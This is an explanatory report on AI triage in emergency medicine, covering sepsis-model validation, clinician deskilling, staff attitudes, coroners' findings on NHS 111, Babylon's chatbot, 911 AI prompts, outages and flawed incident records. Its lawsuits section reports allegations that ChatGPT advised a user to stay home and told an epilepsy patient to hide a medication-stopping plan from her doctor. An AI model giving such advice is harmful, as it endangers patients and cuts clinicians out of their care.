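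Hundreds of US hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis prediction model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They calculated the chance that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Results from other outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

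One likely reason was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so some of the model's correct warnings came too late to be useful. Epic released a revised model in 2022 that adjusts to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The revised model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at every site.

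The revised model still gives staff many false alarms. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The test is also least informative about the moment of triage. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients already met the criteria for sepsis soon after they arrived, and they are the ones a triage nurse most needs to recognize. The results were also weaker when the researchers judged each score at the time staff see it instead of judging each patient's whole stay. When single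 scores were used to predict sepsis in the next four hours, the revised model's results fell to between 0.75 and 0.86.

The US joint statement's call for independent validation would have helped here if hospitals had followed it before installing the model. Outsiders found the fault and Epic replaced the model, which is how the principle should work. But the Michigan study came three years after the launch, and nobody had the power to make hospitals switch afterwards. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version in August 2025, while 95 were using the new one. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the revised model on its own patients. They measured how well the revised model predicts sepsis, so it is still unknown whether it saves lives.

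### Whether staff lose skills

The best-known measurement of deskilling in medicine comes from outside emergency care, in colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the software, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it.

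The researchers compared those unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the AI was introduced. In the earlier examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the later ones, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, or one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

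The doctors also became much busier. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it is unclear how much of the decline would have happened anyway. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. That would harm patients just as much on a day without AI, but it might be easier to reverse.

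This study and Taylor's both compare periods before and after a launch in busy departments where other things changed at the same time. Only one of the results favors AI. Taylor's study is far larger, but it would be inconsistent to accept one study and dismiss the other because of its design.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of triage. Once the tool in Taylor's study was running, nurses rated patients with its suggestion on the screen, so the results can't show how well they would have done without it. The loss might be smaller in triage, because a nurse still has to question the patient and measure vital signs before the software can suggest anything. But the nurse might no longer practice putting those findings together.

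Measuring this would not be difficult. The Mount Sinai study recorded nurses' own predictions for tens of thousands of patients. A department could similarly record the triage levels nurses assign before it introduces a tool, and again a year later, with the tool's suggestion hidden until the nurse has entered a rating. It would need a similar department without AI for comparison, since nurses gain experience and staff leave over a year.

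### What nurses and doctors say

For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed triage nurses at two large hospitals in Shanghai. They invited 24 nurses, and 20 agreed. They used the first two interviews to test their questions. Of the remaining 18 nurses, ten had used an AI triage system.

One nurse asked what would happen if staff followed the system's prompts strictly and a patient's treatment was delayed: "Who is the subject of this responsibility?" The nurse also said that staff would have no idea how to use such a system, so the hospital apparently did not have one yet and the question was hypothetical. Nurses who did use a system could change its rating when they disagreed, but they had no clear rule on how far this right extended.

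Under Chinese law, according to Saleem and colleagues, the hospital is ordinarily the main defendant when treatment injures a patient, and it can recover money from the manufacturer if the product was defective. A nurse who followed the prompts would therefore not usually have to pay. This leaves open whether the hospital would discipline the nurse and who would have to explain the delay to the family.

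Mao and colleagues think junior nurses may follow the system in complex cases because they lack experience. Senior nurses may recognize that a rating is wrong but hesitate to change it for fear of a dispute afterwards. This hesitation differs from automation bias, although both look the same in the software's log. Training nurses to spot the system's errors wouldn't help someone who has already spotted one. That nurse needs to know that the hospital will support a reasonable override even if the patient later gets worse.

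The other complaints were more practical. One nurse described window after window popping up while they entered a patient's details, and by then five or six people were waiting. Another feared that the system would slow down at peak hours and lose what staff had typed, forcing them to triage everyone again by hand. Head nurses helped recruit participants, which may have made some of them cautious about criticizing their hospital's software.

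Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed only nurses with at least three months' experience of an AI triage system. They invited all 196 eligible nurses at nine pilot hospitals in Shanghai and received 162 usable responses (82.7%). This gives the study the best sample of the staff studies here, though it covers one system in one city.

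The survey measured psychological safety, meaning whether nurses felt able to question the AI, override it or report concerns without fear of blame. Nurses who felt safer had more favorable attitudes to the system. A nurse one standard deviation above average on safety scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on attitude, after allowing for how well the system suited the work and how clear its explanations were. The survey can't show which came first. Nurses who like the system may also give more generous ratings to other things around it, including their managers.

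Jiang and colleagues studied what makes nurses willing to use AI, so their final outcome was the intention to use it. A nurse who trusted every suggestion would score highly on intention without using the system well. The nurses also viewed the system more favorably when they found its explanations clear, but experiments have shown that people can like explanations without using them to catch errors. For patients, it would be more useful to know whether nurses who feel safe override the system more often when it is wrong, but a questionnaire can't measure that.

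Most emergency doctors surveyed in Turkey wanted to share responsibility with the companies that make the software. In *Perceptions and concerns of emergency medicine practitioners about artificial intelligence*, Ahun, Demir and colleagues (2023) surveyed 167 of the country's roughly 2,500 emergency specialists between December 2022 and April 2023 about harm from AI triage in a pandemic. About 63% agreed that manufacturers could be accountable as well as the practitioner, while 13% agreed that the practitioner alone should be responsible and 24% that the manufacturers alone should be. The most widely supported statement, at 79%, was that responsibility depends on the nature of the complication.

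That last answer is sensible, but a hospital couldn't work out from it what to write in its rules. The questions were also hypothetical. The researchers shared the survey openly on social media as well as by email, so nobody knows how many doctors saw it and ignored it. The respondents were all doctors, who gain from a shared-responsibility rule, and the survey didn't include nurses or software companies. Still, a majority took a position close to that of the US joint statement, three years before it appeared.

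American emergency physicians sounded more optimistic in *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Shy, Baloescu and colleagues (2026). The researchers emailed members of the American College of Emergency Physicians and also invited people at a conference to take part. They received 658 responses, equal to 2% of the College's membership, and describe the sample as nonrepresentative. Physicians with a strong interest in AI were probably more likely to answer.

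Three-quarters of the physicians surveyed believed that AI makes clinical work more efficient, and 57% that it improves the quality of care. Some worried about bias (38%) or job losses (12%). Only 15% reported AI use for operations such as triage, capacity management or staffing, so most were not judging triage software from experience. However, 31% used AI tools that their hospital had not provided, such as ChatGPT. None of the 23 studies reviewed by Saleem and colleagues tested a generative language model, so some physicians were already using a kind of AI that these studies had not evaluated in emergency departments.

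Junior staff may need the most help with AI tools. One project in Saleem's review introduced a tool for suspected heart attacks at 12 Australian emergency departments, where residents and interns had the most trouble understanding its output. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists were also the most easily misled by wrong suggestions. If both findings hold in triage, hospitals that assign their newest nurses to the triage desk because the software will support them are relying on the nurses least able to check it.

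### Measuring what staff worry about

The deployment studies and the staff studies overlap little. Taylor and colleagues measured nurses' agreement with the tool but could not tell whether they agreed out of conviction, habit or fear. Jiang and colleagues measured fear of blame without examining what nurses did with wrong suggestions. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* describes a voice-operated triage system whose developers involved future users in its design but did not formally assess even whether nurses accepted it.

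Staff can tell researchers what to look for, but their opinions can't replace these measurements. If a nurse believes that AI misjudges complex patients, or a doctor believes that it saves time, researchers have reason to test those beliefs. Hospitals could record most of the data needed.

| Worry | Basis in the staff studies | What a hospital could record |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for a wrong rating | Nurses in Shanghai lacked clear rules on responsibility | Who reviewed each disputed rating, and whether discipline followed |
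| Accepting wrong advice | Mao and colleagues expect it of junior nurses | The nurse's rating before and after seeing the suggestion |
| Loss of clinical judgment | Clinicians in one study that Saleem and colleagues reviewed feared losing their feel for a patient | Ratings without AI, before the launch and every year after it |
| Slow or failing software | A nurse feared delays and lost entries at peak hours | Interruptions in service, and the length of the queue when they happened |

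Asking nurses for their own rating before showing them the AI's suggestion would reveal the most, because it separates independent agreement from acceptance of the suggestion. It also adds a step to every assessment, which lengthens the queue. A department could limit the delay by doing this for a random one in ten patients. That would be enough for a large department to learn within months how often its nurses change a correct rating to a wrong one after seeing the suggestion.

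Fear of blame is harder to measure, because nurses may not admit to it in a survey that their employer distributes. A hospital group could instead promise in writing not to punish reasonable overrides, introduce the promise at some sites before others, and compare nurses' overrides across sites. If experienced nurses then override the software more often and most of the additional overrides are right, fear had been stopping them from recording correct ratings.

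## Incidents and outages held against the principles

The Shanghai nurse who asked who would answer for a delay caused by AI triage had no known precedent to consult. No coroner, court or official safety body seems to have ruled on a case in which AI triage advice harmed a patient of an emergency service. Web searches for such a case covered coroners' reports and health safety investigations in England, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, and news and court coverage up to early December 2026. They did not include a record-by-record search of US device reports, the AI Incident Database or the hazard reports of ECRI, a US patient safety organization, so those sources may contain a case.

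Coroners have examined deaths that followed triage with older software, and patients and doctors have made serious complaints about chatbots. Emergency services have also lost all use of their computers, and these outages are the best evidence of what happens when a service depends on computers.

### Deaths after calls to NHS 111

Call handlers for NHS 111, England's urgent medical advice line, use NHS Pathways. NHS Digital (2020), which was then responsible for the software, describes it as decision support used by every 111 provider and some ambulance services. Clinicians write the questions, the call handler asks them, and the answers determine how urgent the case is. The software isn't AI in the sense of a program that learns from data, but it divides the work between a person and a program much as an AI tool would. After a death, a coroner may examine in public how that division worked.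 A coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must report it to those who could act, and they have 56 days to reply.

Hannah Royle died in July 2020 after her parents sought help from 111. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Hannah Royle Prevention of future deaths report* (2021), the service failed to triage her appropriately based on what her parents said, and the avoidable delay led to a cardiac arrest. The call handlers didn't complete the algorithm correctly or allow for Hannah's disabilities and her inability to speak for herself. Automation bias doesn't explain these errors, because the handlers weren't following the program properly.

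AI might help with this kind of failure. Beekman reports that Seattle's Fire Department first used Corti's software to check completed calls because its staff could review only a small percentage of them for missed questions. Checking Hannah's call afterwards would have been too late to help her, but checking earlier calls might have identified handlers who needed more training before she became ill.

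Sebastian Hibberd's case raises more doubts about the software. He was six when part of his bowel collapsed, and he had a cardiac arrest at home while waiting for treatment. Staff had missed the warning signs, but Digital Health reported that the coroner, Ian Arrow, also said the algorithm had not "adequately assisted" them. According to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Coroner Warns NHS England More People Will Die Unless Action is Taken*, Arrow asked for a review of whether repeated calls about the same child should trigger an assessment of the need for a face-to-face appointment. Such a trigger is a better safeguard than telling handlers to be careful, because it works even when nobody recognizes the illness. A service could add the same rule to an AI system.

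A coroner can also find a fault that probably didn't cause the death. Alexander Davidson, 17, died in 2018 from an infected pancreatic cyst after four telephone assessments by 111, two hospital admissions and three contacts with his family doctor. Pulse's *Coroner calls for changes to NHS 111 following death of young adult* reports that the coroner thought Davidson might not have understood some medical terms, and found the questions about vomiting and diarrhea unclear. Different treatment probably wouldn't have saved him. A rule that only harmful errors must be reported would miss this fault, although another patient who misunderstood the questions might have a treatable illness.

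Chloe Ellis filled in an NHS 111 online assessment that recorded her use of oral contraceptives and raised the possibility of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The clinicians who saw her at Dewsbury District Hospital had no access to the assessment and seem to have been less suspicious of an embolism. The coroner suggested in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chloe Ellis* (2025) that access could act as a failsafe when emergency staff take an inadequate history. Most of the frameworks concentrate on a clinician's power to reject the software's suggestions, which is useless if the clinician never sees them.

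The newest of these reports concerns two triage systems that may rate the same symptoms differently. *Theo Tuikubulau* (Wiltshire, 2026), an assistant coroner's report on a child's death, went to NHS England on January 6, three and a half years after the investigation began. NHS England had agreed to review whether the two systems rate ineffective breathing and respiratory distress consistently. It had not yet done so, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2026), so the coroner considered the risk unresolved. A call handler could not have fixed such a mismatch by overriding the software, because each handler sees only one system.

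Healthcare IT News' *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls* counts 11 deaths in which coroners raised concerns about NHS Pathways. NHS Digital disputed the criticism. It had turned down one requested tool because the tool might delay CPR advice, but had revised the questions on agonal breathing, the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest, every year from 2014 to 2017. This is a reasonable way to handle a coroner's concern, because a change that would have helped one patient can slow the response to others.

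### Babylon's symptom checker

The best-documented complaints about an automated triage chatbot concern Babylon Health, a British company that has since failed. Its symptom checker asked users about their condition, listed possible causes and gave advice. David Watkins, a cancer specialist at a London hospital, posted videos of tests in which it appeared to miss signs of serious illness. Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as 'troll'* (2020) reports that the patients in these tests were hypothetical and that Watkins said he had first warned the company three years earlier.

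Babylon published data on the tests and called Watkins a troll. It said its clinicians had investigated 100 of the tests and corrected 20 errors, MedCity News reported, but it didn't say which errors. It also said no patient had reported harm.

The 20 corrections show that the tool made mistakes, since the company had no reason to invent them. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because Watkins was looking for cases the chatbot would get wrong. The absence of patient complaints is weak evidence of safety, because users who die at home can't complain and those who ignore bad advice and go to the hospital have little reason to.

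The complaints also exposed a problem with accountability. Iacobucci wrote in *The BMJ* that four regulators oversaw AI in UK health care and that accountability was still lacking. According to Patient Safety Learning, the UK's medical device regulator later told Watkins in a letter that it had "concerns" about the symptom checker and was exploring how to address them. Lintern (2021) reported the admission in March 2021, when, by the company's account, people had already used the tool millions of times.

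It isn't clear how much AI Babylon's software used. According to The Week's *Babylon Health*, Hugh Harvey, a doctor and former employee, said the algorithm was little more than a decision tree in a spreadsheet. If so, the most prominent "AI triage" controversy of its time was about software similar to NHS Pathways, but without a call handler.

### AI on emergency lines

Seattle uses AI to suggest that dispatchers transfer some 911 callers to a nurse line, and nobody has shown that these prompts have harmed anyone. In 2019 a technology officer in the city government warned the Fire Department in a memo that using AI on medical calls carried equity risks, and recommended precautions that included a plan to share details with the public. These recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*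 (2026). EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the memo mentioned bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the city to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

Seattle also has an ordinance that requires the city council to approve surveillance technology before departments use it. The Fire Department says the software is exempt because it doesn't store audio or identify callers, according to The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026). But the department's 2019 agreement with Corti described software that trains itself on actual calls. The agreement may not describe the current system, but a council review would have settled whether it does.

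The city's record-keeping makes any harm hard to find. In 2022 the Fire Department exempted ambulances ordered through the nurse line from its time standards and from tracking. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the fire chief told a council committee it was up to American Medical Response, the ambulance contractor, to track these calls. The company has since settled the lawsuit over Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait.

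Most callers whom the nurse line triages still go to the hospital in the contractor's ambulances, according to The Seattle Times. For many patients, accepting an AI prompt therefore means riding in an ambulance that the city doesn't time instead of one that it does. The University of Washington is evaluating the software, but it can't conclude much about safety without the contractor's waiting times. The evaluation matters for more than low-priority calls, because the department's medical director said in 2025 that the next step was to use the system for more serious ones.

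The 32% rise in nurse-line transfers does not show how often dispatchers follow the prompts, although The Next Web infers from it that they do so more often than not. Transfers would rise by the same number whether dispatchers accepted 100 of 1,000 prompts or 100 of 110. Assessing how independently dispatchers decide would require a log of accepted and rejected prompts.

New Orleans limits its AI more tightly. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* reports that the software answers only when someone calls from within 200 meters of a car crash already logged in the dispatch system. The software asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. If so, it tells the caller that help is on the way and to stay on the line only if they were involved or have new information. For every 20 calls about one crash, the AI handles 15 to 18. *New Orleans hoping limited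 AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026) reports that the city uses the AI because dispatchers receive over a thousand emergency calls a day.

The agency audited every AI call in the trial phase and said staff found all of them "processed properly", but it didn't define the term. The worrying case is a caller near a crash who has chest pain, hears a machine and hangs up. That call might have passed if the audit checked only whether the software followed its script.

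In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, people answer the emergency line and an AI agent called Ava answers the non-emergency line. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reports that Ava has handled more than 200,000 calls since late 2024, but gives no error figures. People sometimes call the wrong number in an emergency, so the county needs to know how often Ava misses one, which the call count alone doesn't show. If reviewers checked 200,000 calls and found no serious misses, the true rate would probably be below one in 65,000.

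### Lawsuits over chatbot advice

Two lawsuits reported in 2026 allege that ChatGPT kept people from getting medical care. No court has tested the allegations in either case.

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) describes his allegations. Winters had recurrent dizzy spells, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, advised him to stay home and limit his movement. He later asked about tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot described it as probably not dangerous. The next day he was hospitalized with a pulmonary embolism that nearly killed him. According to the suit, doctors thought his lack of movement had likely caused it.

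OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that blaming chatbots alone oversimplifies how people make medical decisions. The suit also accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

Going by the dates in the suit, the chatbot's answer about the groin delayed care by about a day at most. Its earlier advice to stay home probably matters more, if Winters can prove it, because that advice may have helped cause the clot as well as delaying a diagnosis. Winters says the chatbot at first told him to consult a professional but gradually stopped. A test that asks a chatbot one question per case would not detect such a change.

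Winters wants the court to order that ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. This would work only if the software recognized the emergency, which ChatGPT Health often failed to do in the tests. Ending the conversation could also leave a frightened person with nobody to ask. Requiring ChatGPT to display an emergency number repeatedly would be less risky.

In the other case, a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle died after following what her parents say was ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine. *Don't Tell the Doctor* (Gueta, 2026), published by the Israeli news site ynet, reports their allegation that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI said that newer versions are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention. If the parents are right, the software gave bad advice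 and also cut out the doctor who could have corrected it, and no hospital's oversight policy covers a conversation that the hospital doesn't know about.

### When the computers stop

None of the following outages involved AI triage, but they show what happened when emergency services lost computers they relied on.

On October 26, 1992, the London Ambulance Service moved its whole control room to a new computer dispatch system. The software needed almost perfect information about where every ambulance was and what its crew was doing. As errors accumulated, it found fewer ambulances to send. Warning messages filled the screens, and people who were still waiting added to the load by calling again. The official inquiry concluded in 1993 that the system's design had fatal flaws, although the system hadn't failed in a technical sense during its first two days.

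Staff went back to a half-manual method on the second afternoon, in which the computer still recorded and printed the calls but people chose the ambulances. This worked for about a week, until the system froze in the early hours of November 4 and its backup didn't take over. A programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory with every dispatch. Staff then switched entirely to paper, and London had no computer dispatch until 1996. Newspapers attributed 20 to 30 deaths to late ambulances, but nobody has established that number.

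The half-manual method failed because it still depended on the computer. A triage department has a similar weakness if its fallback is to ignore the AI's suggestions but keep using the same screens.

On August 4, 2022, criminals hacked the software company Advanced, whose Adastra system handled patients' records for about 85% of NHS 111 services. The service stayed open, with call handlers using pen and paper, and health officials warned family doctors in London to expect more patients from 111. Some of the company's products took weeks to restore and others took months. In 2025 the UK's data protection regulator fined Advanced £3.07 million. The attackers had entered through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication, an extra login check. Nobody seems to have published how many callers received a wrong rating or how much longer they waited, so the outage shows that services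 can fall back on paper, but not how safe that was.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. In Alaska, 911 lines failed in many places for hours, and the state police published other numbers to call. Many family doctors in England lost access to their records system and wrote prescriptions by hand, but the 999 emergency number kept working.

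Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, who monitored hospitals' internet services from outside, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals that day. At least 239 of the 1,098 affected services dealt directly with patients, and more than half of the services were back within six hours. The researchers could tell which services were offline but not what happened to the patients.

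The two recent outages hit many services at once because those services shared a supplier. A dispatch center that plans to pass calls to its neighbor during an outage should therefore check whether the neighbor uses the same software. Likewise, if one company's AI model rates patients in a hundred hospitals, diverting ambulances from one of them to another won't help when the model goes down.

### Why incident records mislead

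Incident databases show what can go wrong with AI triage but not how often, because they rarely record how many times a system worked. The 11 deaths linked to NHS Pathways came from a service that assesses more than 16.5 million calls a year. Even if all 11 had happened in one year, that would be one for every 1.5 million calls. This figure is not a death rate, because coroners investigate only some deaths and raise concerns about the software in only some of those.

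Many incidents also never reach a database. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) found that the online tools patients use to contact family doctors had contributed to some safety incidents, which staff did not always report. One patient who had been told to use such a tool got a late diagnosis of skin cancer, which may have made more complex surgery necessary. Clinical Services Journal's *HSSIB highlights patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* reports that national reporting systems held few such incidents, which conflicted with what doctors, patients and academics told the investigators. In *Workforce and patient safety*, HSSIB recommended that NHS England evaluate the tools' risks, taking practices' experience into account.

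Reporting is weaker still for chatbots. Reiter (2026), in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, points out that governments don't require reports of harm from chatbots as they do for medicines and devices, and that most people have never heard of the websites that collect such stories. Health services can find some cases in their own records. Reiter cites a search of Danish psychiatric notes that found 38 cases of harm from chatbot use, in fewer than one in a thousand of the service's patients. An emergency department could also ask each arriving patient whether they had consulted a chatbot and what it advised, though this would miss patients who stayed home and either recovered or died.

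Even a reported incident may not mention AI. In 2025 a London patient was invited to a diabetic screening because an AI summary of his records falsely said he had diabetes. The summary also included a made-up hospital address. Nolan (2025) reports that NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error. A person may well have failed to check the summary, but a later search of the records for AI errors would miss a case filed under human error.

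US device reports have the same problem. In a 2024 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports to the FDA about devices with AI. AI may have contributed to the reported event in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. ECRI's annual lists of technology hazards rank what its experts consider most worrying and don't count incidents, so they don't fill the gap. Its 2026 list put misuse of AI chatbots first and poor preparation for a sudden loss of electronic systems second.

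Databases can also wrongly attribute harm to AI. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in the organization's incident monitor, classifies the harm as "Physical (death)" and links the AI to a wrongful death lawsuit. But that lawsuit is about Pamela Hogan, who called 911 in April 2022, 20 months before the live prompts began. AI wrote the entry's explanation, and apparently nobody compared the dates. Another entry, OECD's *Babylon Health AI Chatbot Faces Criticism Over Unsafe Medical Advice* (2020), treats Watkins's criticism itself as an indication of harm to patients. A researcher who used this monitor to count deaths and injuries from AI triage would include both cases.

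Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used records of this kind to measure how often people rely too much on AI. They took 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws largely on news reports. Three language models, given the same instructions, classified each incident by whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The researchers counted an incident only if all three models classified it as over-reliance, and one researcher checked the models' ratings. By this method, incidents of over-reliance increased between 2015 and 2025 and made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

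Requiring three models to agree should reduce false positives, but it also excludes cases on which they disagree. It doesn't help when the record leaves out what the person did. A news story about a nurse who followed a wrong AI rating will probably leave out whether the nurse checked it, and all three models might label the case over-reliance. The method also excludes people who ignored correct advice, like the Copenhagen dispatchers who missed cardiac arrests despite an alert. The rise in incidents could reflect more over-reliance, more use of AI or more press interest.

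### The principles against the incidents

Incidents have had little visible influence on the frameworks. SAPEA's advice on foreign suppliers and EENA's on backup connections both responded to recent interruptions in service, but none of the hospital texts seems to base a principle on a particular triage incident. ACEP and its partners revised their joint statement within four months, but nothing in the changes suggests an incident prompted them. By comparison, someone must at least reply to a coroner's report.

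The table below applies the test introduced at the start. The test's three results are labeled "not followed", "followed, no help" and "different cause", which means the principle doesn't address what went wrong. Many entries are judgments, and some are unknown because nobody has established the facts. More human oversight would have made little difference in several cases, because the problem was an untracked ambulance, an assessment that clinicians couldn't see or a supplier's failure.

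| Incident | What is established | Human oversight | Accountability | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse overrides KATE at UMass Memorial | An anecdote; no harm from the override shown | Followed, no help: the nurse's judgment was probably worse than the tool's | Unknown | Different cause: the nurse did not defer to the tool |
| Hannah Royle, 2020 (no AI) | Coroner's findings | Followed, no help: people controlled the calls and made the errors | Followed, no help: the inquest came after her death | Different cause: handlers didn't complete the algorithm correctly |
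| Chloe Ellis (online assessment) | Coroner's concerns | Different cause: clinicians couldn't see the assessment | Unknown | Different cause: the hospital made too little use of the software |
| Pamela Hogan, 2022 (before live AI prompts) | A wait of over ten hours; contractor settled | Different cause: approving the transfer wouldn't have shortened the wait | Not followed: the city had stopped tracking such waits | Different cause |
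| Seattle's AI prompts, since 2023 | No harm shown; evaluation under way | Unknown: dispatchers decide, but nobody has published how often they reject a prompt | Not followed: callers didn't know, and the 2019 advice had little effect | Unknown |
| Babylon's symptom checker | Company corrected 20 errors; no harm to a patient shown | Not followed: the chatbot advised users directly | Not followed: four regulators, but a lack of accountability | Unknown |
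| Winters and ChatGPT | Allegations only | Not followed, if the claims are true: no clinician saw the advice | Unknown: the court hasn't decided | Unknown |
| London Ambulance Service, 1992 (no AI) | Official inquiry | Not followed: staff couldn't easily correct the system's errors | Followed, no help: the inquiry came afterwards | Not followed: the backup didn't work |
| Attack on NHS 111's supplier, 2022 (no AI) | Regulator's findings; effect on patients unmeasured | Different cause | Followed, no help: the fine came in 2025 | Followed, with unknown effect: paper kept the service open |
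| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (no AI) | Disruption measured at 759 US hospitals | Different cause | Unknown | Mixed: some services had a working fallback, others lost their phone lines |
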